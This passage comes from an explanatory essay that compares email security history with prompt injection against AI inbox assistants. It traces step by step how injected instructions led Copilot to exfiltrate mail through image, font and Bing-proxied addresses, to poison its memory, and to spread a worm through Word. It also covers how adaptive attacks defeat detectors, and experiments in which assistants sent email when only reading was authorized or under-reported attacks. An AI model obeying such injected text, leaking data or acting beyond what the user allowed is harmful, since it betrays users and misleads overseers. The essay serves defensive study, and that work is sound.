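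Drafts have the same weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a reply written by the quarantined model could contain sensitive data in encoded form, or new injected instructions for the user's coworkers. CaMeL's tags can restrict who receives private data, but an instruction copied from a stranger's email may not be private, so a worm like Morris II could still spread if the policy allowed untrusted text in outgoing mail.

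An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for situations such as a cookie notice. When the researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, the agent followed its plan and clicked it, an attack they call "branch steering". An inbox assistant that plans to forward urgent messages to the manager would have a similar weakness, since a stranger can make any message sound urgent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form text.

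Some attacks do not need an injected instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer in which the assistant follows the user's steps but uses the attacker's bank account number. *PIPES* (2026) cites earlier research in which misleading information alone fooled an agent. A false invoice can deceive an assistant in the same way it can deceive a person.

A policy can require the account number to come from the company's supplier list. This works for known suppliers, but a new supplier's number may appear only on the invoice. A user who tells the assistant to pay that invoice has in effect approved whatever number is on it. Garby and colleagues think data-flow controls can't solve such cases. The software can trace the number to the invoice, but someone still has to find out whether the invoice is genuine.

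## Blocking what a message can send out

Splitting an assistant between two models requires rebuilding it, but a vendor can also leave the model as it is and block the routes by which data gets out. Email developers began blocking such routes long before inbox assistants existed, because displaying an HTML message can make a mail program contact a server the sender chose.

### How an image reports back

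An HTML message can give a web address for a picture instead of containing it, and the mail program fetches the picture when it displays the message. The server receives the full address and usually logs it. The sender can choose any text for the part after the server's name, so a company can put a different code in each copy of a mailing and see from the log whose copy caused each request.

Marketers were doing this by 1999 with invisible images, often a single pixel. Smith (1999), in *The Web Bug FAQ*, printed an example from his own junk mail with his email address written out in the image's web address. Loading the image also revealed the time, the browser type and the reader's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. If the browser sent a cookie, an identifier that a site had stored on the computer earlier, the sender could link the email address to the person's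 website visits. Smith listed Microsoft among the companies that had used the technique in email marketing.

Email tracking later became routine. For *I never signed up for this!* (2018), Englehardt, Han and Narayanan signed up for mailing lists and collected 12,618 emails from 902 sites. About 70% contained known trackers, and about 29% sent the recipient's email address to at least one outside company when displayed. All the emails were commercial mailings, so the figures don't describe a typical inbox.

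### Images off by default

Smith knew of no method for removing only the tracking images, since web pages also used invisible images for spacing. Mail programs instead blocked all remote images. In May 2003, Hotmail gave users the option of blocking images from people outside their contact lists, according to Internet News' *Hotmail Targets Web Beacons* (2003). Outlook 2003 then blocked them by default and showed a red X in place of each picture until the user clicked to download it. Microsoft's *How to use the Automatic Picture Download Setting feature* explains that the company wanted to stop junk mailers from learning which addresses had a reader. In the web version of Outlook, the block covered any content that could report back, whether or not it did, according to Microsoft's *How to Disable Blocking of Web Beacons*.

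Outlook still loaded pictures from colleagues on the same mail server and from senders on the user's safe list. It also had to download the blocked pictures before the user could reply to, forward or print a message. Mosher (2003), in *Outlook*, thought this made the feature seem incomplete. She was answering a publisher whose newsletter had lost most of its layout, and suggested that the publisher ask readers to add the newsletter to their safe lists. ClickZ's *Blocked E-Mail Images* complained that readers no longer saw advertisements and that senders could no longer count them.

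Gmail also used to ask before showing images. Rae-Grant announced in *Images Now Showing* (December 2013) that it would display them automatically and fetch them through Google's proxy servers, which make requests on users' behalf. Word to the Wise's *Gmail deploys image proxy servers* (2013) found that Google was rewriting each image address, apparently during delivery, so that it pointed to a Google server and included the original address.

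The table compares what a sender can learn, following Englehardt and colleagues' account of proxies.

| What the sender can learn | Mail program fetches the image | Proxy fetches the image | Image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's IP address, device and cookies | Yes, though some programs withhold cookies | No | No |
| When the reader opened the message | Yes | Depends on when the proxy fetches | No |
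| Data in the image address | Yes | Yes | No |

The proxy has to pass on the data in the address, because the sender's server uses the address to find the image. Englehardt and colleagues noted that a proxy can make this leak harder to prevent, since the mail program no longer contacts the tracker directly and so can't block it. Of the 16 mail programs and services they tested, four used a proxy and five blocked images in ordinary mail by default.

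A proxy is a reasonable compromise for ordinary mail. The sender writes the image address before sending the message, so the address can contain only what the sender already knows. The danger is much greater if something on the recipient's side completes the address with text the sender has never seen.

### EFAIL

In 2018, researchers got mail programs to do this with decrypted mail. OpenPGP and S/MIME are standards for encrypting a message so that someone who copies it from a server cannot read it. Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018), in *Efail*, assumed that an attacker had copied an encrypted message, perhaps years earlier, but did not have the key. The recipient's mail program did have it. In the simpler version of the attack, the program decrypts the message and sends out the text:

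1. The attacker puts the encrypted text into a new message, between a piece of HTML that begins an image address and another that ends it.
2. The recipient opens the message. The mail program decrypts the middle part and joins all three parts into one page.
3. The decrypted text is now inside the image address. The program requests the image, and the attacker's server logs the text.

Five mail programs were vulnerable to this version of the attack. Apple's programs for the Mac and the iPhone loaded remote images without the user's permission, so the attack worked once the user opened the message. The other three, including Thunderbird, required further action from the user.

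The other version works on programs that keep the parts separate, because the attacker changes the encrypted text itself. S/MIME encrypts a message in blocks. If *C*ᵢ is an encrypted block and *D* is decryption with the key, the readable block is

*P*ᵢ = *D*(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining anything with itself in this way gives zeros. An attacker who knows *P*ᵢ and wants the block to read *P*′ can replace the previous encrypted block with

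*X* = *C*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *P*ᵢ ⊕ *P*′

Decryption then gives *D*(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *X* = *P*′, without the attacker needing the key. The attacker can easily guess one block of plaintext because S/MIME messages usually begin with the same header text. By repeating the step, the attacker can write an image address into the message around the secret text. Each change garbles the neighbouring block, so the attacker arranges the HTML so that the program ignores the garbled parts.

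Poddebniak and colleagues got data out of 23 of the 35 programs they tested with S/MIME and 10 of the 28 they tested with OpenPGP. Their website, EFAIL, gives 25 for S/MIME. OpenPGP did better partly because it checks for altered messages, though several programs displayed the altered text anyway, with only a warning.

Blocking remote images was not enough to prevent all this, because HTML has many other features that fetch something from a server. Only 13 of 48 mail programs loaded remote images by default, but the researchers tried a long list of these other features and got past the blocking in 22 programs. Style sheets, which set a page's fonts and colors, worked in 11. Some programs also contacted outside servers for reasons unrelated to HTML, such as checking whether a sender's certificate was still valid.

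An EFAIL attacker sent a message containing only HTML and encrypted text. The recipient's mail program decrypted the text with the recipient's key, then sent it out through its ordinary display functions. This required no malware, whereas Melissa had to run a macro first.

### When the assistant writes the address

An assistant's model can write private text into an image address itself, as it did in EchoLeak, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with any encryption. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger traces the technique to attacks in 2023, including his own on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft fixed it first, followed by the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others.

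In the autumn of 2025, Rehberger found another route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, later numbered CVE-2026-24299. Copilot could write a small web page and display it in a preview. Microsoft's software removed image elements from these pages, but a style sheet could still request a background picture or a font. The attack on Word went like this:

1. The user opens a shared document that contains an injected instruction, and types a greeting to Copilot.
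2. Copilot follows the instruction and searches the user's mailbox for a particular email.
3. It writes a page whose style sheet asks for a font from the attacker's server, with the text of the email in the font's address.
4. The preview normally stays hidden until the user selects it, but the instruction also tells Copilot to show it. The browser requests the font, and the attacker's server logs the email.

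As a further safeguard, Microsoft used a content security policy, which lists the servers from which a browser may load a page's images, fonts and other material. But the list varied among the many Microsoft sites and programs that Copilot runs inside, and the rules were looser for fonts than for images. Rehberger also found entries that seemed to belong to test systems and individual employees, which suggests that nobody was controlling the lists closely. He reported the problem in October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on March 5, 2026.

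### An approved service that forwards requests

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis made public on June 15, 2026, got data out through a server that was properly on the list. It began with a link, which an attacker could send by email or chat. The link led to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft site and contained a search query. Copilot treated the query as an instruction. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes what followed a single click:

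1. Copilot searches the user's mailbox, takes the title of an email and writes it into an image address in its answer.
2. Microsoft's software is supposed to turn any HTML in the answer into harmless text, but it does so only when the answer is complete. The browser displays the answer as it arrives, so it has already requested the image.
3. The image address points to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the content security policy allows. Bing has a function that takes the address of a picture and fetches the picture to analyze it.
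4. Bing's server requests the address it was given, which is on the attacker's server and contains the title.

An email's subject line can be valuable by itself, since many services put a login code there. Varonis wrote that the attack could also reach calendar entries and company files. The Next Web pointed out that security tools were unlikely to flag a link to a real Microsoft domain. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical, although Microsoft scored it only 6.5 out of 10 and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

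Encrypted mail has a problem similar to the late clean-up. Poddebniak and colleagues warned that OpenPGP software may pass on parts of a long message while still decrypting it, and report only at the end that someone has altered the message. By then a mail program may have displayed the text and made the request. An assistant's software therefore has to check each piece of an answer before showing it, as Varonis recommends.

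The detour through Bing is harder to block. A browser applies the content security policy only to requests it makes itself, and this request went to an approved address. The browser can't control what Bing's server does next. EchoLeak used a Teams service in the same way. Many useful services fetch addresses that users give them, including image searches, link previews and translation tools. An image proxy like Gmail's is designed to do this, so a vendor that approved one without limiting the addresses it accepts would reopen the channel. Whoever maintains the list of approved addresses needs to know what each service does with an address, even if the vendor owns the service.

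### Restrictions for an assistant

The strictest option is to load no remote content in the assistant's replies. The software is more likely to block all of it by allowing only a few harmless elements, such as headings and tables, than by trying to remove every element that can fetch something. EFAIL and Rehberger's font attack both succeeded through elements that a filter had missed. This restriction would inconvenience users less than Outlook's did in 2003, because an answer about someone's mail is mostly text, while many newsletters were mostly pictures.

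If the assistant must load some outside content, the next best option is to limit it to a short list of approved servers. The assistant's maker should enforce that list within the assistant, because relying on the surrounding website's policy would leave the assistant less protected on sites with looser policies.

Another option is to check whether a web address existed before the conversation. According to Embrace The Red, Google and OpenAI use their search indexes for this, and their assistants automatically open only addresses that are already public. An address containing a user's private text would almost certainly not be in the index. Rehberger recommends the check but says that small amounts of data can still leak, because the choice of address conveys information. If an attacker has 1,000 public pages in the index, opening one of them can convey any three-digit number, and opening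 two in order can convey a six-digit login code. Stealing a long document this way would take thousands of requests, which the software could detect or limit.

The same rules have to cover links and browsing tools. Rehberger got Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to open an address containing everything in its memory about the user, without using an image. A link in a reply is safer because the user has to click it, but most people don't read a long address before clicking. The software could show only links it has copied unchanged from a stored message, since the model could not have added private text to those.

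This older email fix transfers to assistants unusually well. The software checks where a request is going without needing to recognize the injected instruction, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording or translating it. Repeated attempts don't help either, because even if the model obeys, no data leaks through an image that the software never requests. Rehberger calls outside communication the only part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" that vendors can realistically control in Copilot. That seems a little too strong, because a company can also keep strangers' mail out of the context window, though users would lose more.

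Copilot's restrictions failed repeatedly, through a missed element, a check that ran too late and an approved service that forwarded requests. These were ordinary software faults, and Microsoft could correct them without making the model better at resisting injected instructions.

### Harm without an outgoing request

An injected instruction can do harm without contacting any server, for example by making the assistant write a false summary, delete messages or change calendar entries. Poddebniak and colleagues noted a similar limit in EFAIL. They called blocking network requests a short-term solution, since an attacker who can alter encrypted mail could also tamper with an attachment so that it does damage later. Rules about image addresses also don't cover email that the assistant is allowed to send, which needs its own limits on recipients.

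Rehberger demonstrated this kind of harm with Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. An instruction in a document made Copilot store false facts about the user and a preference for Chinese, so it answered English questions in Chinese in later conversations. Other instructions made it delete genuine notes. In one test he also used the memory to steal data, by storing a note with an instruction to put any password the user later mentioned into a font address. Blocking the font request would have protected the password but left the note in place.

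Microsoft reported the memory attacks as fixed in December 2025. The memory feature was on by default, and the user's only sign of a change was a notice in small type that Copilot had updated its memory. According to Rehberger's April 2026 reading of Microsoft's documentation, such changes left no entry in the audit log, so a company that suspected an attack could not have used it to find out whose assistants had been altered.

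## Scanning for attacks and patching flaws

Antivirus scanners look for signs of an attack in the message or file itself, whereas a block on outgoing requests works regardless of what the attacker's message contains.

### Signatures and new variants

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware, usually a string of bytes from its code. To create one, an antivirus company obtains a sample, chooses a pattern that appears in every copy, checks that harmless files don't contain it, and publishes it. Each customer's scanner downloads the update and compares incoming files with its list of signatures. Melissa's signature had to come from its macro, because the document around the macro was different each time Melissa infected another of the user's files.

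A scanner that relies on signatures lets a new worm through until the update arrives. Suppose a worm has a reproduction number of 3, like the hypothetical one described earlier, and each round of infection takes an hour. If its copies always reach new people, one victim becomes 1,093 after six hours and about 797,000 after twelve. A signature that takes half a day to arrive may come too late for most of the people it could have protected.

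Melissa and ILOVEYOU also travelled as readable code, so a recipient who knew a little programming could edit them and send out a variant. Within days of the ILOVEYOU outbreak, variants were arriving with other subject lines, including one that posed as a receipt for a Mother's Day gift. A new subject line could get past a mail filter that looked for the original one. Changing the part of the code that served as the signature could get a variant past a scanner, and the antivirus company then had to find a sample and write a new signature.

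Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already described a virus that makes such changes by itself. The virus adds random, useless statements between the ones it needs each time it copies itself. The copies all do the same harm, but a long pattern taken from one may not match the next. Scanner makers can respond with looser rules, such as flagging any macro that reads the address book and sends mail. This catches new variants, but it also flags the legitimate programs that Outlook's restrictions broke in 2000.

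### Why no scanner can be perfect

Cohen also argued that no program can correctly identify every virus. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, *D*. Given any program, *D* always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. An attacker writes a program, *CV*, that contains a copy of *D* and starts by running *D* on *CV* itself.
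3. If *D* answers that *CV* is a virus, *CV* stops without infecting anything. It is then not a virus, and *D* was wrong.
4. If *D* answers that *CV* is not a virus, *CV* infects other programs, and *D* was wrong again.
5. *D* gives a wrong answer either way, so there can be no perfect detector.

Cohen thought that watching what a program does would not solve the problem. His example was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program. A compiler may legitimately produce a new version of itself, so it is a virus by his definition, but it does this only when given certain text. To predict whether it will, a detector has to judge the text by its appearance, which leads back to the original problem.

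The journal version of *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes defense against viruses as infeasible "in large classes of systems". The argument rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Detectors that are allowed to make mistakes or answer "not sure" are still possible. For example, a detector that flags every program never misses a virus.

Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. His example was a virus with a known number in its first line, and a scanner that refuses to run any program starting with that number. He added that an attacker who knows the scheme can change the number. Evans (2017) wrote in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Much malware copies something antivirus companies have already seen, so a scanner with current signatures can stop most known malware, even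 though an attacker can write something new to get past it.

### Scoring mail for injected instructions

The closest counterpart to a signature scanner is a tool that searches text for phrases common in injected instructions. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), such tools are fast and rarely make mistakes on known wording, but they miss paraphrases.

A classifier copes better with paraphrases. Its developers train a model, usually a small one, on examples of attacks and harmless text, and it then gives each new message *m* a score *s*(*m*). The software flags the message if

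*s*(*m*) ≥ *t*

where *t* is a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also flags more harmless mail. *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes that classifiers raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection. In an inbox, a security newsletter or a warning from the IT department might cause the same trouble.

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains an injected instruction, and a classifier catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. These invented rates give the following result for 10 million messages:

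| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The chance that a flagged message is an attack is 99/(99 + 99,999), or about 0.1%. Someone who receives 100 messages a day would get about one false alarm a day and about one real attack every 1,000 days. That person would soon learn to release flagged messages without much thought, just as Outlook users learned to click through warnings.

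Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 100,000. A second classifier that checks only the flagged messages would help. If it had the same rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, alongside 98 attacks. But classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

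The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the software does with the flagged message. Deleting it could lose a customer's order. Disabling the assistant's sending tools while it handles the message does much less harm, so a vendor that does this can set a lower threshold for flagging.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide here. In the example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of detection on 18,350 web pages, also reports the false-alarm rate. Some published classifiers have very high false-alarm rates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tests fifteen detectors, including some of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It excludes two others because they flagged every piece of harmless text from software projects' introductory README files.

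### Attackers who adapt

Many tests of detectors use a fixed set of attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, the simulated attacker uses six types of attack, gets no feedback from the detector and never changes its approach. This is a reasonable model of a criminal who sends the same copied text to thousands of people, but not of one who studies a failure and tries something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defenses against attackers who do adapt. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used four methods, each of which proposes a text, scores the system's response and uses the score to improve the next attempt:

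- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks.
- Search keeps the most promising texts and has a language model write variations on them.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 participants in an online competition.

The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defense.

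| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the text for the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording, refined by computer, to the prompt | 96% to 98% (jailbreaks) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% (jailbreaks) |
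| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

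Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Together, human participants eventually succeeded in every scenario they attempted, including a smaller set where the search method succeeded 69% of the time.

These percentages measure what an attacker with plenty of computing power can achieve after many attempts, not the chance that a single email works. In the tests of classifiers, the attacker could also see the classifier's score after each attempt. A stranger who emails an employee normally can't see a score, but can practice beforehand on an openly available classifier or by subscribing to the same assistant. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers used different tests for different ones.

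Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office procedure, so a classifier could not have flagged them without also flagging much ordinary mail. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attempts. Signature scanners are useful for similar reasons.

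*AlignSentinel* (2026) provides some counterevidence. It reports a detector that made almost no errors on injected instructions in tool outputs and missed only slightly more attacks when the researchers adapted the attacks to it. But most of the twelve defenses also had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. *AlignSentinel*'s result would be more convincing if independent researchers had tried hard to break the detector and failed.

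#### The same email, true or false

A classifier that reads only the email may lack the information it needs. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed some authority for its request, for example that company policy had already approved an automatic reply, while the other made an ordinary request. Neither email told the model to ignore its instructions.

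They then tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier, which scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message. Guessing scores 0.5. The test was hard for classifiers trained mainly to spot typical attack wording, and the right answer depended partly on what the user had authorized, which could not be determined from the email alone.

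One remedy is to give the detector more information. *Passing the Test You Trained On* includes a test in which a general language model receives both the user's request and a tool's output, and judges whether the output is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. Such a detector could recognize that the user wanted only a summary, but it still could not tell whether a manager had really approved a refund.

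Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base an informal impossibility argument on cases like this. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. The assistant will sometimes obey an attacker if it accepts such claims, or ignore a real approval if it rejects them. Unlike Cohen's logical proof about programs, this argument depends on the assistant having no way to check the claim. It is much weaker when the software can look up the approval in a company system.

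The same researchers built an automated attacker that varied such claims, and it succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks. They also found that a model can resist an attack without reporting it. They gave two models 4,300 emails containing human-written injected instructions and told them to summarize the mail and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent anything it shouldn't have. The ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the attacks, but a version trained to resist injection flagged only 54.6%. A company that relied on the second model's reports would have underestimated how often it was attacked.

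A detector that is itself a language model can also be manipulated by the attacker's text, because it has to process that text to judge it. A signature scanner only compares bytes and never carries out the file's instructions. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* quotes Håkon Måløy, who built the self-copying attack on Copilot for Word, as writing that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". The worst a separate detector with no tools can do is give a wrong verdict.

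### Patches and the delay before they work

A scanner looks for attacks, while a patch removes a flaw that attacks depend on. In March 2001, Microsoft released a patch for the false-label bug in Internet Explorer with security bulletin MS01-020. Nimda exploited that bug in September, almost six months later, on computers that still lacked the patch. Someone usually had to hear about a patch, download it and install it on each computer, and companies had reason to test it first.

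The vendor of a cloud assistant can protect every customer at once by changing the software on its own servers, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. How long customers wait for a fix then depends on the vendor. In December 2025, Varonis, which also found SearchLeak, reported a group of flaws called CoSnitch in the consumer version of Copilot. A single click on a link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt and send out data from a connected mailbox. Microsoft introduced some protections in February 2026 and completed the fix on August 18, according to Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026).

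That is about eight months, longer than Nimda's victims had to install their patch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* rates the flaws' severity at 8.8 out of 10. Users had no patch to install, though they could have disconnected their mail from Copilot if they had known about the problem. In 2001, a careful user could be safe on the day the bulletin came out.

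Some cloud fixes still depend on the customer. iTnews reported on two other flaws that Måløy found in Copilot. Microsoft fixed one, which involved Copilot's memory, for all customers automatically. The other let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook, and its fix works only if the company has turned on a setting that labels external senders. A company that leaves the setting off is in much the same position as one that had not installed MS01-020.

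### Microsoft's two fixes for the Word attack

Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word shows what can happen when the vendor acts promptly and can reach everyone. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, says that he gave Microsoft the steps to reproduce the attack, videos and the exact prompts he had used. The original 90-day period before publication was extended twice, to 144 days. The accounts in TechRadar and iTnews give this sequence:

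| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms the behavior |
| Early April | Microsoft releases a reworked editing feature, which stops Måløy's original prompt; he gets a reworded one through the same week, and Microsoft opens a second case |
| July 14 | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| July 15 | Måløy makes the attack work again, using the newer GPT-5.6 |
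| July 28 | After offering Microsoft two more weeks, Måløy publishes; he can still reproduce the attack |

Microsoft told The Register, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It said it uses safeguards at several points and keeps strengthening them, and it advised customers to be careful with content from unknown sources and to review what the AI produces. Måløy wrote that the two attempts "did not close the class", as quoted in The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

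Both statements can be true. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack* (2026), Microsoft's changes blocked the original prompts and resolved the problems Måløy had described in two earlier reports, but modified prompts still worked. If "the findings" means the prompts Microsoft received, it had addressed them, but a customer could easily take the statement to mean that the attack no longer worked. Microsoft had been more direct in June, when it wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", as The Next Web reported.

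Willison (2026) found it unsurprising that no fix covered the whole class of attack. But Måløy withheld his prompts, for good reason, so outsiders can't easily repeat his tests, and the claim that the attack survived the July upgrade rests on his account. The published reports also don't include the attack's success rate before and after each change, so Microsoft may have made the attack considerably harder without stopping it.

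For the Internet Explorer bug fixed in MS01-020, Microsoft's engineers could go through the table of content types and confirm that the browser no longer ran any of them without asking. For Copilot, they could test the prompts they had and others they thought of, but not every wording of the same instruction. A model upgrade also changes how Copilot responds to every text, so Microsoft has to repeat its earlier tests after each upgrade in case an old prompt works again.

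Parts of the attack do allow a more exact fix. For example, ordinary code could block white text on a white background in new documents, regardless of the hidden instruction. The attacker would then have to leave the copied instruction where a reader might see it. This wouldn't stop Copilot from changing the financial figures, but it would make the spread easier to notice.

Fixing Copilot also does not remove the instruction from documents that already contain it. An antivirus program can search a disk for Melissa's macro, but a search for one known prompt would miss reworded copies. Gridinsoft points out that Word's Document Inspector does not detect white text on a white background, and hidden text can have innocent causes, such as a template or a formatting mistake.

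Måløy suggested that documents made with AI should record their sources and the model's edits, so that a company cleaning up after an attack could trace which files came from an infected one. Cohen proposed a similar record in 1984, which would list the users who had affected each file. He was surprised that none of the systems he examined kept even a basic version.

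## Where natural-language instructions break the comparison

A company can use a record of sources to trace where a piece of text came from, but not to determine whether an assistant should follow instructions in it. *ContextLure* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit harmless conversation history, concludes that only a separate policy on actions can establish permission. Office applies a simpler rule to macros, running those signed by a trusted publisher and blocking unsigned ones from the internet, so a macro's origin largely determines whether it may run.

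That rule is hard to carry over to an inbox assistant, because injected instructions differ from macros and scripts in five ways:

1. Code has a format that software can recognize and refuse, while an instruction is ordinary text.
2. A mail program can display a message without running it, but an assistant must interpret the text to be useful.
3. Legitimate mail contains requests, and whether to follow one depends on the sender, the user and the task.
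4. Code runs the same way each time, while a model follows an instruction with some probability.
5. Rewording an instruction costs the attacker almost nothing.

### Text without a file type

Office can detect that a document contains a macro without knowing what the macro is for, and that was enough for the macro block of 2022. A sentence asking for a file has no equivalent mark for software to detect, and it looks the same whether a manager or a thief wrote it.

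Developers try to mark the source of each piece of text with role tags. Ye and colleagues tested how much these tags influence a model. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation in which each participant had a recognizable style. Text in the style of one role scored 83% to 85% for that role, whether the tags were correct, missing or wrong. The model therefore identified the speaker mostly by writing style, which a stranger can imitate.

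A file's format did not always show whether an email attachment was dangerous. A Word document had the same file extension with or without a macro, and Bagle's password-protected archive hid its contents from scanners. With an assistant, the incoming message has no recognizable format for injected instructions, but the outgoing actions do have one, since ordinary code can read a tool call as reliably as Outlook read a file extension. The exception is a false summary, which is ordinary text like the message itself.

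### Reading as interpretation

Outlook 2007 displays messages without a script interpreter, but an inbox assistant can't remove its interpreter, because that is the language model that writes the summary. Schneier on Security describes the influence of data on a model's behavior as one of the technology's most powerful features and also the reason prompt injection is possible.

Displaying HTML is a kind of interpretation too, since the sender's markup controls the fonts and layout. It became fairly safe once mail programs accepted only markup that could do little harm. A developer can restrict an assistant similarly by having a model without tools return only a date or one of five folders. A malicious sender could still make it return the wrong date or folder, but could not add an instruction to the answer.

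The restriction works less well for summaries and drafts, where users want free text. They would have to give up some of the assistant's most useful features to get the same protection.

### Two emails about an invoice

Suppose Priya works in a company's accounts department and has told her inbox assistant to handle routine requests from suppliers. Tom, a supplier's bookkeeper, emails to ask her to send a copy of the latest invoice to an outside auditor. He says, truthfully, that Priya's manager has approved this. The assistant should forward the invoice.

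In April, a nearly identical email arrives from Tom's account, with a different address for the auditor. Someone has taken over the account and the manager has approved nothing, so the assistant should not forward the invoice.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze cases like this using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Nissenbaum described those norms using five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an assistant's actions.

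| Parameter | What both emails claim | Truth in March | Truth in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender: who makes the request | Tom | Tom | Someone using Tom's account |
| Receiver: who gets the information | The auditor | The auditor | The attacker |
| Subject: whose information it is | The company's and the supplier's | As claimed | As claimed |
| Information type | An invoice | An invoice | An invoice |
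| Transmission principle: on what authority | The manager's approval | The manager's approval | None |

Neither email contains hidden text or a command to disregard the model's instructions, so a filter that reads only the emails can't distinguish the one it should stop. The right action also depends on what Priya asked for. If she had asked only for a summary of her mail, forwarding the invoice would have been wrong in both months.

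#### Testing the user's permission

The paired-email experiment, whose classifier results appeared earlier, also tested whether assistants do only what the user has authorized. Some user requests, such as a request for a summary, allowed only reading, while others allowed replies. The table shows how often the assistant sent an email.

| Model | Reading only, ordinary email | Reading only, email claiming authority | Replies allowed, ordinary email | Replies allowed, email claiming authority |
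|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The rates should have been 0% in the first two columns and about 100% in the last two. The false claim of authority made only a small difference. The larger problem was that both models often sent mail when the user had asked only for information, and the version with security training did so more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training may have taught the model to resist typical attack wording without teaching it to judge whether it had permission to act.

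Llama 3.3 is now an old model, and stronger ones handle fixed emails much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent mail in only 0.67% of a sample of 150 read-only scenarios. The researchers then had a second copy of the same model, which could see the assistant's standing instructions, revise the emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. This automated attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, and it eventually succeeded in 96.7%, the figure reported earlier.

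Successful attacks most often included a forged earlier message from the user, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated as the user's own instruction. A mail system could often expose such a forgery by checking the user's sent messages. But the researchers describe giving the assistant only a tool for sending mail, so the 96.7% figure applies to an assistant that could not look anything up.

#### Clearer permission

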